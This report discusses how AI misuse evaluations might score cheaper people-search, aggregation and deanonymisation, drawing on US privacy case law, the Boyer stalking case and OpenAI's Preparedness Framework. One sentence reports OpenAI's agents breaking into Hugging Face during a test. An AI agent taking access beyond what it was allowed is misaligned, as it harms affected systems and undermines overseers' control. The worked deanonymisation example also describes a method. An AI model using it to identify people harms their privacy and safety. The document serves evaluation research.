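# Counting cheaper search and aggregation as a capability in AI misuse evaluations

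## Why cheaper search is hard to score in a misuse evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could seriously help someone who wants to do harm. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, often with outside evaluators or government institutes. They test mostly for weapons and cyberattacks, where they worry that the model will teach an attacker something the attacker could not otherwise learn. But some misuse needs no new knowledge. If a stalker wants to find out where a person works, colleagues and neighbours already know, and a model with a search tool only reduces the time and effort it takes to find out. Evaluators have no settled way to score this kind of help.

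### The Boyer case

The difficulty is older than AI. On 29 July 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an internet-based information broker, $20 for the date of birth of Amy Lynn Boyer, a fellow New Hampshire resident. The broker found several women of that name but not the right one, so Youens sent it Boyer's home address, which he already had, and kept ordering. He also bought her social security number for $45, her place of work for $109 and a home address for $30, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in *Remsburg v. Docusearch et al* (2002). Docusearch took the social security number from a credit header, the block of personal details at the top of a credit report. Its first search for her employer failed, and it refunded the fee. When Youens ordered again, a subcontractor telephoned Boyer, gave a false identity and reason for calling, and got the answer from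 her. Youens received it on 8 September. On 15 October he drove to her workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself.

After the refund, Youens had spent $204 over about six weeks. Everything he bought was available without AI, and anyone could have learned where Boyer worked by following her there, but the lookup still mattered. *Brokered Abuse* (2024), a legal study of the data-broker trade, quotes the website where he described what he found: "Most importantly: her current employment."

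Boyer's mother sued, and the federal judge referred the open questions of state law to the Supreme Court of New Hampshire. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003), the court held that a work address "cannot be private" where the public can readily observe it, so obtaining it did not intrude on a person's seclusion. The court also held that a broker owes reasonable care to the person whose details it sells, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results, especially when the broker does not know the client or the client's purpose. A broker can therefore be negligent for selling a stranger information that is already public.

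The case is an imperfect example of searching, since the social security number came from a credit agency and the workplace from a lie. Docusearch largely sold time and know-how, and the price of both has dropped. Youens paid $30 for a home address in 1999. In 2013, according to *Brokered Abuse*, a stalker bought Judge Timothy Corrigan's home address for less than $2 and later fired at the house, missing Corrigan's head by 1.6 inches.

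### Evaluations, uplift and baselines

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of what an AI system can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it may have. Dangerous-capability evaluations are narrower and concern what a particular person could accomplish with the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno rates the danger as significant if the capability also lets more people do the harm, or makes it substantially faster, larger in scale, more reliable or easier to conceal. Because cost is a constraint, a model could meet the definition of dangerous by making a search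 cheap, without supplying any new information.

Developers test their own models, as OpenAI does under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for tracking capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. They also rely increasingly on external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time.

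A misuse evaluation needs a baseline, which is what the same person could do without the model and how much time, effort and money it would take. Uplift is the difference between that baseline and what the person achieves with the model. Researchers measure it directly with an uplift study, in which some participants have the model and others have only, for instance, ordinary internet access. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the human contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

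Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, uses it for changes between successive versions of a model. Two developers who both publish an uplift figure may therefore have made different comparisons.

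Even with the definition fixed, a search task can produce almost any score. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio,

U = performance of human with AI ÷ performance of human alone,

so that U = 1 means no help and U = 5 a fivefold gain. If the person could do nothing alone, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. They treat that result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny. Now take an invented investigator who identifies eight people out of ten unaided, at five hours a case, and eight out of ten with a model, at ten minutes a case. Scored by accuracy, U is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and the model gave no uplift. Scored by correct identifications per hour, the investigator goes from 0.16 to 4.8, and U is 30. Either measure is legitimate, since the ratio works with accuracy and with items processed per minute. The flag stays down in both cases, because the investigator could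 already do the job. Replace the investigator with a novice who has one free evening, and the unaided score may well be zero and the flag goes up. Much of the result therefore depends on which measure and which person the evaluator picks before the test begins.

### "It is already on the internet"

Evaluators often discount a model's answer if they find it on a public web page. Developers write a similar discount into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's thresholds for weapons and for cyberattacks, both of which count only material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

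Without a rule that excludes publicly available information, a model that could recite a chemistry textbook would fail the test, and the evaluation would no longer separate dangerous models from those that only repeat textbook knowledge. The rule also works fairly well for instructions, because a person who has found a recipe once does not have to find it again. Looking people up, however, takes a new search for each target, so the attacker pays again for every victim, and cheaper searches mean more victims for the same money.

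The remark that something is "already on the internet" is also a claim about the baseline, because it implies that a motivated person would have found the information anyway, with an effort they were willing to make. That may be true, but evaluators seldom check. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely include a measurement of what people could do with ordinary web search.

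The assumption is doubtful for finding people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that models pick up the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, but for less money and in minutes instead of hours. Their tests cost $1 to $4 a profile. When naming the owner of an anonymous account takes hours of skilled labour, people reserve the effort for targets who seem worth it. At a few dollars each, a former partner, a rude commenter or every member of a forum may seem worth it. The searcher no longer needs the skill either. An evaluator who asks the model one question about one person will see neither change.

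Not every saving of time is a dangerous capability. *Brokered Abuse* is harshly critical of data brokers but acknowledges that people use them to trace heirs, find lost relatives and learn that an acquaintance is under a restraining order. Search engines had already replaced many trips to the county courthouse. If any time saved counted as a dangerous capability, evaluators would have to flag every improvement in web search, and people would soon ignore the warnings. Evaluators need a way to specify how large a saving matters, for which users and for which harms.

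Few have so far tried to score cheaper search. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Finding people is not on that list. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left out privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. Privacy researchers have mostly studied other problems. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection for users' chats. The remaining topics, including the collection of scattered public facts about a person, made up less than 8%.

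### What a model can supply

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) means finding information in sources that anyone may lawfully consult or buy, such as social-media posts, property deeds, company websites and old newsletters. The false telephone call to Amy Boyer does not count as OSINT. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, investigators first used language models for single steps of this work, like sorting documents, picking out names and summarising reports, while a person still ran the investigation.

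An OSINT agent is an AI model that plans and carries out an investigation itself, using search and browsing tools. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested such agents on anonymised interviews. The model wrote a search query, read the results and decided whether to search again. It had to give its answer after at most ten searches.

Such an agent can perform aggregation, which is joining separate facts into a record that reveals more than any one of them. It can also perform re-identification, or deanonymisation, which is finding the real person behind a record or account that carries no name. Both weaken what American courts have called practical obscurity, the protection that public information has because finding or combining it takes effort.

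A model's help to an investigator can take three forms, and the discount for public information suits them unequally:

- An unpublished fact is in no source that the investigator could consult. A new flaw in a piece of software is one example, and so is an answer that a person gives only when asked.
- A buried fact is one that somebody has published but that takes time or skill to find.
- A joined conclusion is in no single source and exists only once somebody has put facts from several places together.

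*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories: what a keyword search returns, what a reader can infer from the context of one document, and what an agent can assemble from several. In one of its examples of inference, a blogger complains of waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and a model can tell from this that the blogger lives in Melbourne. In this report, that counts as a joined conclusion, because the model has combined the post with general knowledge of where drivers make such turns.

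The forms can mix, as in this invented case. A woman writes on a forum for recovering gamblers under the name Marram. Over four years and 900 posts, she lets slip three harmless details: the small town she lives in, the fact that she plays the viola in an amateur orchestra, and her time in last spring's county marathon. Someone gives an agent the link to her account and asks who she is.

The agent reads the posts and picks out the three details, which are buried facts that any reader could have collected in a weekend. It then finds the marathon's results page and a scanned concert programme from the orchestra, which are also buried facts. The results list three runners from the town who finished in that time, the programme lists eight viola players, and one name is on both lists. That name is a joined conclusion, because no page connects it with Marram or with gambling.

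The agent supplied only published facts. If it had posed as an old friend and written to the orchestra's secretary to ask which evening the violas rehearse, the reply would have been an unpublished fact, much like the answer the subcontractor got from Boyer by telephone.

An evaluator who checked the agent's sources one at a time would find a forum, a list of runners and a concert programme, and pass them all as public. The harm is in the one line that names her. Yet a patient person with the same three details might have found the name in a few evenings, so the model did nothing beyond human ability. Whether its help counts as a dangerous capability depends on how much effort the search used to take and how many people would have made that effort.

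To settle that, an evaluator can start with how courts answered the same question about paper files and early databases. Those answers help frame a rule for when a fall in cost counts as a capability. What to test depends on how few facts it takes to identify a person and on what AI agents have already done. The evaluator can then set the baseline, build and run the test, and use the cost per target to estimate harm and decide about release.

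## What courts have said when public facts become easy to collect

Since the 1980s, American judges have argued about whether people keep any privacy interest in facts that strangers could already learn, once machines make those facts easy to collect. Most of the cases concern government files and police tracking. None is about AI, but in each one someone said, as evaluators now do, that the information was available anyway.

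### Charles Medico's rap sheet

By 1989 the FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested the sheets of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released its data on three of the Medicos after they died. For the fourth, Charles, the requesters asked only for "matters of public record".

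Arrests, convictions and sentences are public events, usually documented in court files. The requesters argued that Medico therefore had almost no interest in withholding a list of them, and a federal appeals court largely agreed. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent.

Justice John Paul Stevens rejected the requesters' view as a "cramped notion of personal privacy". He saw a "vast difference" between what someone might find by "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations" and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for the protection that the summary would remove.

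Because the government had paid to prepare, index and maintain the files, Stevens inferred that the separate items were not "freely available" to anyone, officials included. If they had been, nobody would have needed FOIA to get them. He also cited the laws that restrict who may see a rap sheet, and concluded that Congress had recognised that a compilation can affect privacy with a force that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". Forty-seven states drew the same distinction by restricting access to criminal-history summaries, even though the events in the summaries were on record.

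Stevens also gave weight to the fact that people forget. In an earlier case, law students had asked for summaries of disciplinary hearings at the Air Force Academy. The Academy had already posted the summaries on 40 squadron bulletin boards, mostly without names, but the Court still allowed a judge to strike out identifying details before release, because a former colleague might recognise a cadet whose offence everyone else had forgotten. Stevens reasoned that ordinary citizens have a similar privacy interest in the forgotten parts of their past, which the FBI kept in computerised rap sheets until the subject turned 80.

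The press also argued that the public had good reason to learn about a defence contractor with links to a corrupt politician. Stevens replied that Congress wrote FOIA to show citizens "what their government is up to", and that Medico's arrests would reveal nothing directly about the congressman or the Pentagon. He refused to consider who was asking, because under FOIA the FBI could not release the sheet to a reporter and refuse it to a neighbour, an employer or a landlord. The Court therefore ruled on private citizens' rap sheets as a class and did not weigh Medico's circumstances.

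Justice Harry Blackmun agreed about Medico but thought the rule too broad. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress with a five-year-old conviction for tax fraud, whose rap sheet voters would have every reason to see. The courthouse files also stayed open after the ruling, so a rival with money for a diligent search could still assemble Medico's history, while a local newspaper might not be able to. Practical obscurity therefore protects people least from those who can afford to search.

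### The price of following a car

Stevens described the difference in effort but did not measure it, and measuring it became more pressing when police began to track suspects electronically. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches, and police generally need a warrant from a judge for anything that counts as a "search". For decades, courts had held that following a car on public roads was not a search, because anyone could see the car.

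In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. Five relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the monitoring, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had also joined the trespass opinion, agreed with him on that point. So five justices accepted that a person can have a privacy interest in movements that were all visible from the street.

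Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and police would have paid for that only in an unusually important case. GPS made this kind of tracking easy and cheap. He still accepted short-term tracking on public streets, and he placed the limit somewhere before four weeks but declined to say exactly where.

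He also gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. The title refers to Alito's remark that in the eighteenth century this kind of tracking would have required a very tiny constable hidden in a coach. They valued an hour of an FBI agent's time at $50. To follow a car covertly, police surround it with five cars, each with one agent and $5 in running costs. With a beeper, a radio transmitter that police can detect from a few miles away, they need one car and two agents. A GPS device takes four agent-hours to fit and remove and costs $40 a month in service fees. Phone companies set their own rates for tracking a customer for the police.

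| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car with a beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone tracking, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

From these figures they proposed a rule of thumb. A new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the surveillance would have cost without it:

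cost of the old method ÷ cost of the new method ≥ 10.

The rule fits the earlier cases. Following someone with five cars for 28 days cost about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, and the Supreme Court had allowed police to use beepers on public roads without a warrant. Using a beeper costs 295 times as much as using GPS. A rule that allows the beeper but not the GPS device looks attractive to an evaluator who does not want to flag every improvement in web search.

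Bankston and Soltani's arithmetic is mostly right. They write that the five cars cost "nearly 775 times" as much as GPS, but the totals in their own table give 770. Their staffing assumptions are a bigger issue, because they put two agents in an ordinary pursuit car but only one in each covert car. With two in each, the covert method costs $525 an hour and the ratio rises to 1,470. Both ratios are far above ten, so neither correction changes the conclusion about GPS.

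When the cost ratio is close to ten, the result depends on how long the police track someone and which older method the judge compares with GPS. On their figures, beeper tracking costs $200 plus $105 an hour, and GPS costs $240 for any period up to a month. The ratio reaches ten only after about 21 hours. For half a day of tracking it is about six, so GPS passes the test. If the comparison is with five cars instead, the ratio reaches ten after about nine hours.

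Bankston and Soltani compare a surveillance technology with the previous generation, which for GPS means the beeper. This method can miss a large change that happens in smaller steps. If three successive tools each cut the cost by a factor of five, the total fall is 125-fold, but no single step reaches tenfold. An evaluator who compares each model only with the one before it could miss a large change in the same way.

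They concede that the factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary" and offer it as one consideration among several. They also leave out the costs of equipment and of reviewing what the surveillance collects, both of which matter more for online investigation than for tracking cars. Reading and comparing what it finds is a large part of an OSINT agent's job.

Their most persuasive figure is the number of agents the FBI would have needed without GPS. After *Jones*, the FBI said it had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following that many people covertly, with five agents each, would have required 15,000 agents on duty around the clock, but the FBI employed only 13,785. It could not have done that much surveillance with its existing staff, however it spent its budget, so the cheaper method also removed a limit on the number of targets.

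### From phone masts to Google's records

Phone records cover nearly everyone and can show where people were in the past, while a GPS device tracks one car from the day somebody attaches it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell sites Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

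In Carpenter v. United States, the Supreme Court repeated Justice Alito's point that following a suspect for a long time had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and observed that police could now do it with "just the click of a button". It also noted two changes not reflected in an hourly price: officers no longer had to decide in advance whom to follow, and they could recover movements that nobody had watched at the time.

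Both changes were central to *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had camera footage of him apparently talking on a phone, but no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google had the data from Location History, an optional service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

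The search had three steps. Google first produced anonymised records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them, and Google sent two hours of each person's movements, including movements outside that radius. Police then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 the Court decided, by six votes to three, that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but treated the location record as Chatrie's property. Kagan stressed that police could reconstruct people's comings and goings in any area "with no real effort". The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. By then, Google had moved the records onto users' own devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants.

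### The mosaic theory after *Chatrie*

The government's main argument was that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. This draws on the mosaic theory, under which police may freely collect single observations but conduct a search once the collected pieces together reveal enough. An appeals court had used the theory in 2010 in *United States v. Maynard*, the case that reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*. Unlike a single trip, a month of car journeys shows what somebody does repeatedly and what they never do.

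The mosaic theory has had critics from the start. Radler (2012) argued that privacy could not justify rules about conduct in plain view of everyone, and regarded *Maynard* as the furthest courts had gone in trying to use it that way. The law professor Orin Kerr thought judges could not apply the theory consistently. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), he asked how much monitoring makes a mosaic, which methods count towards it and how to add them together. Kerr also objected to basing the law on what people expect, because few people know how common a given kind of surveillance is. Bankston and Soltani quote his view that people's guesses are "a poor basis for Fourth Amendment regulation", and answer that a cost ratio avoids this problem because a judge can check costs without asking what anyone expected.

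In Chatrie's case, the appeals panel had applied the theory against the defendant. It found no search because police had only an "individual trip viewed in isolation", according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Kagan rejected this on two grounds. First, a short record can be very revealing if it shows a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. Second, the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of information, so an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

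Kagan also raised practical problems much like Kerr's. If police could get six hours of records without a warrant, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would state and federal investigators each get their own six hours? Kerr had argued that such problems were a reason to drop the mosaic theory and judge each act of surveillance separately, whereas Kagan used them to argue for protecting location records from the first entry.

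Her opinion therefore removes the threshold for phone-location records but keeps much of the concern behind it. She objected to the government's access to "an all-encompassing database", from which it could pick the few hours it wanted. Being able to choose those hours, she wrote, was "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers". Under her opinion, the records are still sensitive because they accumulate, but their protection depends on how much the police can reach, and no longer on how much they took on a particular day.

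Gorsuch asked why it is a search to obtain two hours of a man's movements from Google when an officer may follow him for the same two hours without a warrant and could learn identical information. The majority's best answer is that the officer could not have followed Chatrie, which makes physical tailing the wrong baseline for a search that starts after the event. On the day of the robbery, nobody knew that Chatrie was worth following, and by June, when police applied for the warrant, they could not have recovered his route through physical investigation.

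The dissenters had other objections. Alito thought two hours were too few, which is consistent with his opinion in *Jones*. He also argued that bank records, which police may still obtain without a warrant, can be as revealing as location records. He read the majority as making everything depend on whether a new technology lets police get location information easily. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed to Google. Alito predicted "seismic waves" in the law, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and incremental. The second view seems more accurate, since the holding covers only phone-location records. Courts may still use the mosaic theory for other kinds of data.

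### Taking obscurity apart

Jones's car was in public view, and the courthouse files were public in another sense. Hartzog argues in *The Public Information Fallacy* that "public" has no set definition in law, and that people who rely on the word are often guessing. It can mean that a fact is open to anyone, that many people know it, or that society has an interest in it. In 2016 a group of Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about drug use and sexual preferences. When critics objected, one of the researchers replied, "Data is already public." The data was public in the sense that others could get at it, but hardly anyone knew what a particular user had answered.

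A tester needs something more exact than "public", and *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), by Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman, supplies much of it. The paper describes online information as obscure when it lacks one or more of four things that a stranger needs to find or understand it. A tester can vary each of the four. The last column of the table applies them to Marram, an invented forum user whom an agent identified from her town, her viola and her marathon.

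| Factor | What it means | What a tester can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | A search engine can find the item | Index the orchestra's programme, or leave it reachable only through links on the orchestra's own site |
| Unprotected access | No password or privacy setting blocks the reader | Put the forum posts on an open page, behind free registration, or behind a moderator's approval |
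| Identification | The item points to a particular person | List the runners by full name, by initials, or by race number |
| Clarity | An outsider can understand what the item means | Have Marram name the marathon, or mention only "that hill after the bridge" |

By changing one factor at a time, the tester can see which kind of obscurity the agent overcomes. If the agent still finds Marram when the programme is missing from search engines, but fails when the forum requires a moderator's approval, the forum's owner could restore most of her protection without any change to the model. If she has written only in hints and the agent understands them, she could have protected herself only by writing less, which few people would think to do. An agent that lies to the moderator to get in is no longer doing OSINT, and the tester should record that separately.

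The four factors describe one item at a time, but Medico's history was also obscure because it was scattered across many places and some of it was decades old. To reproduce the rap-sheet problem, a tester should therefore also vary how many sites hold the pieces and how old each piece is.

### Secrets made of unclassified parts

The US government applies similar reasoning to its own information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items, but only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the separate items do not and that meets the normal standard for classification. Earlier orders contained a similar clause.

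Sean Gorman's map shows why officials want such a power. Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used publicly available material to map American industries and the fibre-optic lines that connect them. The Washington Post reported in July 2003 that he could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which communication lines ran into it. Government officials wanted to suppress the work. Richard Clarke, who had recently left as White House cybersecurity chief, said Gorman should hand in his dissertation for a grade and then burn it.

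Each line on the map came from a public source. Together, the lines could show where many of them shared a route, and so where one cut would do the most damage. The map could also show their owners which routes to duplicate, which is an argument against destroying it. The executive order would not have settled the matter, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

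The classification rule is stricter than Stevens's reasoning about rap sheets, because it requires a compilation to reveal something that none of its parts does. Under Stevens's reasoning, Medico's sheet could invade his privacy even if every line repeated a courthouse entry, because the harm lay in how easily someone could read them all together. Marram's name would meet the classification rule. A list of one person's old addresses probably would not, although a stalker might pay for it. Evaluators should score gathering and inference separately, because an agent may be good at the first and poor at the second, and a test that rewards only new conclusions would give the list of addresses no credit.

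### What an evaluator can borrow

Stevens compared the finished summary with the work of assembling it by hand, and an evaluator can do the same with an agent's report. Kagan's attention to reach is also useful. An agent that returns a single name may have read 900 posts and two archives to find it, so the length of the answer is a poor measure of what the agent can do.

The court's refusal to consider who wants a record also fits AI evaluations. The developer of a public model rarely knows whether a user is a reporter or a former partner, and a model that answers one will usually answer the other. This is a reason to evaluate requests by type and not by stated purpose. Blackmun's example of a candidate shows why the types shouldn't be too broad. Test cases should separate private people from politicians, whose records voters have reason to look up.

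In *Chatrie*, Google's service had both kept records of the past and made them easy to search. On the open web, archives and forums kept records long before OSINT agents existed, and a person can also search them after the event. Evaluations of retrospective search should therefore compare the model with a person searching the same archive, and credit the model only for the effort it saves.

The tenfold rule is weaker support because Bankston and Soltani fitted it to a handful of cases about tracking cars, and it does not account for harm. A fall from $10,000 to $1,000 and a fall from ten cents to one cent both meet it, though they would change the behaviour of very different people. An evaluator can still use their method of pricing the old and new ways of doing the same job and publishing the assumptions, without adopting the tenfold threshold.

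Kagan's refusal to set a minimum quantity does not transfer to misuse evaluations either. She had to decide only whether a search had occurred, and a yes leads to a further check, usually a judge's warrant. A private searcher faces no such check. An evaluator also has to estimate how much harm a model could do, which depends partly on whether it can find one person or ten thousand.

These rules mainly bind governments, since FOIA applies to federal agencies and the Fourth Amendment restrains the state. Even so, Just Security points out that *Chatrie* does not settle whether the government may buy comparable data from brokers, as any private party can. The Constitution also protects private publishers. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), which Stevens cited, the Court held that a state could not punish the publication of a dead rape victim's name taken from public records. The New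 Hampshire ruling that Docusearch owed Amy Boyer a duty of care is closer to the private searches that evaluators worry about, but it binds only that state's courts.

Evaluators also learn little from the cases about errors. Stevens noted that rap sheets are sometimes wrong or include information about other people with similar names, but his decision did not depend on it. Google gave the police three names, and prosecutors charged one of those people. A court can find that a search took place without asking how often the method identifies the wrong person. A test of an OSINT agent has to measure that error rate, because a stalker or an angry crowd may act on a wrong name as readily as on a right one.

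## Deciding whether a fall in cost counts as a capability

When AI developers choose which capabilities to test before release, they make a decision similar to the one the courts faced. Most large developers have published policies that explain their choice. These policies deal with weapons and cyberattacks and hardly mention finding people, but they contain rules about cost, and OpenAI's are the most explicit.

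### OpenAI's five criteria

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI gives five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. A risk must meet all of them:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm reaches a very high bar, described below.
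- Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI plans to revise the framework. It announced this on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and it did not mention the five criteria. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, but OpenAI added the criteria later, in version 2. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 3 September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as its first model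 to reach the top cybersecurity level.

For an evaluator of search agents, the important criterion is whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it before "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Any one of these is enough. Something that experts could do in 2021 is still net new if a novice can now do it, if one person can now do it to a thousand victims, or if the price has fallen to what a stalker would pay. An outcome can qualify even if every fact involved was already public.

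Whether an outcome counts as net new depends largely on how the evaluator describes it. "Somebody learns who owns an anonymous account" is not net new, because investigators could do that in 2021. "Somebody with no training works through 500 anonymous accounts for $2,000 and names many of the owners" may well be, given that Lermen and colleagues spent at most $4 a profile in their tests. The same agent could produce both outcomes. The evaluator should therefore write down the actor, the number of targets and the budget before the test starts, so that the result doesn't depend on wording chosen afterwards.

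The fixed date is also useful because a comparison with 2021 shows a large fall in cost that comes in small steps, which Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule can miss.

### Cost in the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each category it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a qualitatively new route. The High level therefore covers harm that people could already cause, and lowering the cost of causing it is one of the main ways a model could increase the risk.

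The biological and chemical threshold covers reductions in the expertise needed to create a threat. A model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and so enables that person to create a known biological or chemical threat. Someone has already worked out how to make a known threat, so the model's contribution is to let a less skilled person make it. The baseline for comparison is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only saved the novice some reading would probably stay below the threshold.

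The cyber threshold is closer to the problem of finding people. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI says it is worried about a greater volume of existing cyberattacks. Familiar kinds of attack can therefore count, provided that the need for skilled labour used to limit their number.

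For AI self-improvement, OpenAI measures time. One of the two ways to reach Critical is for AI to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI also counts concealment for nuclear and radiological weapons, an area it studies but does not yet fully track. There it asks whether a model could speed up access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

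OpenAI already treats easier access to expertise, greater volume, greater speed and easier concealment as dangerous, each in at least one field. If it had a principled reason for leaving people-finding off the list, that reason cannot be that the underlying facts were available.

### The severity bar

The more likely reason is the size of the harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The murder of Amy Boyer falls far below that threshold, as would a hundred similar murders. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms.

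Finding people comes closer to meeting most of the other criteria. Researchers have measured it, and it can be net new if the description includes scale or cost. It is at least partly irremediable, because nobody can make a stalker forget an address, although the victim may be able to move. Plausibility is harder to show, because OpenAI requires a path to harm of the same severity. A government that used agents to unmask thousands of anonymous critics, and then imprisoned or killed them, might cause harm that severe. But a government can order a website to hand over its records, so the evaluator would have to show that the harm depended on the agents.

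OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same revision and for the same reason, saying that its risks did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns those risks to its usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and to its investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI still has responsibilities even where society as a whole must respond. People-finding was never on the list, but the same objection applies to it.

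Developers test a risk differently when it is in one of their tracked categories. For its tracked categories, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available supporting software, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. Outside those categories, a developer may test only whether the model declines a harmful request, which doesn't measure how much help an attacker would get after getting around the refusal.

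OpenAI now has a second, lower bar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" in the older bar means at least 2,000 deaths, the new death threshold is a fortieth of that. OpenAI published the document on 28 May and still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The lower bar would not help much with stalking, because a thousand users who each find one victim are not a single incident.

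In the newer document, OpenAI also puts a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains" in the lowest of three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The middle tier covers information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, so OpenAI gives weight to how hard information is to find, even when it is public. In the cyber table, a model reaches the middle tier if it removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from attacking at scale.

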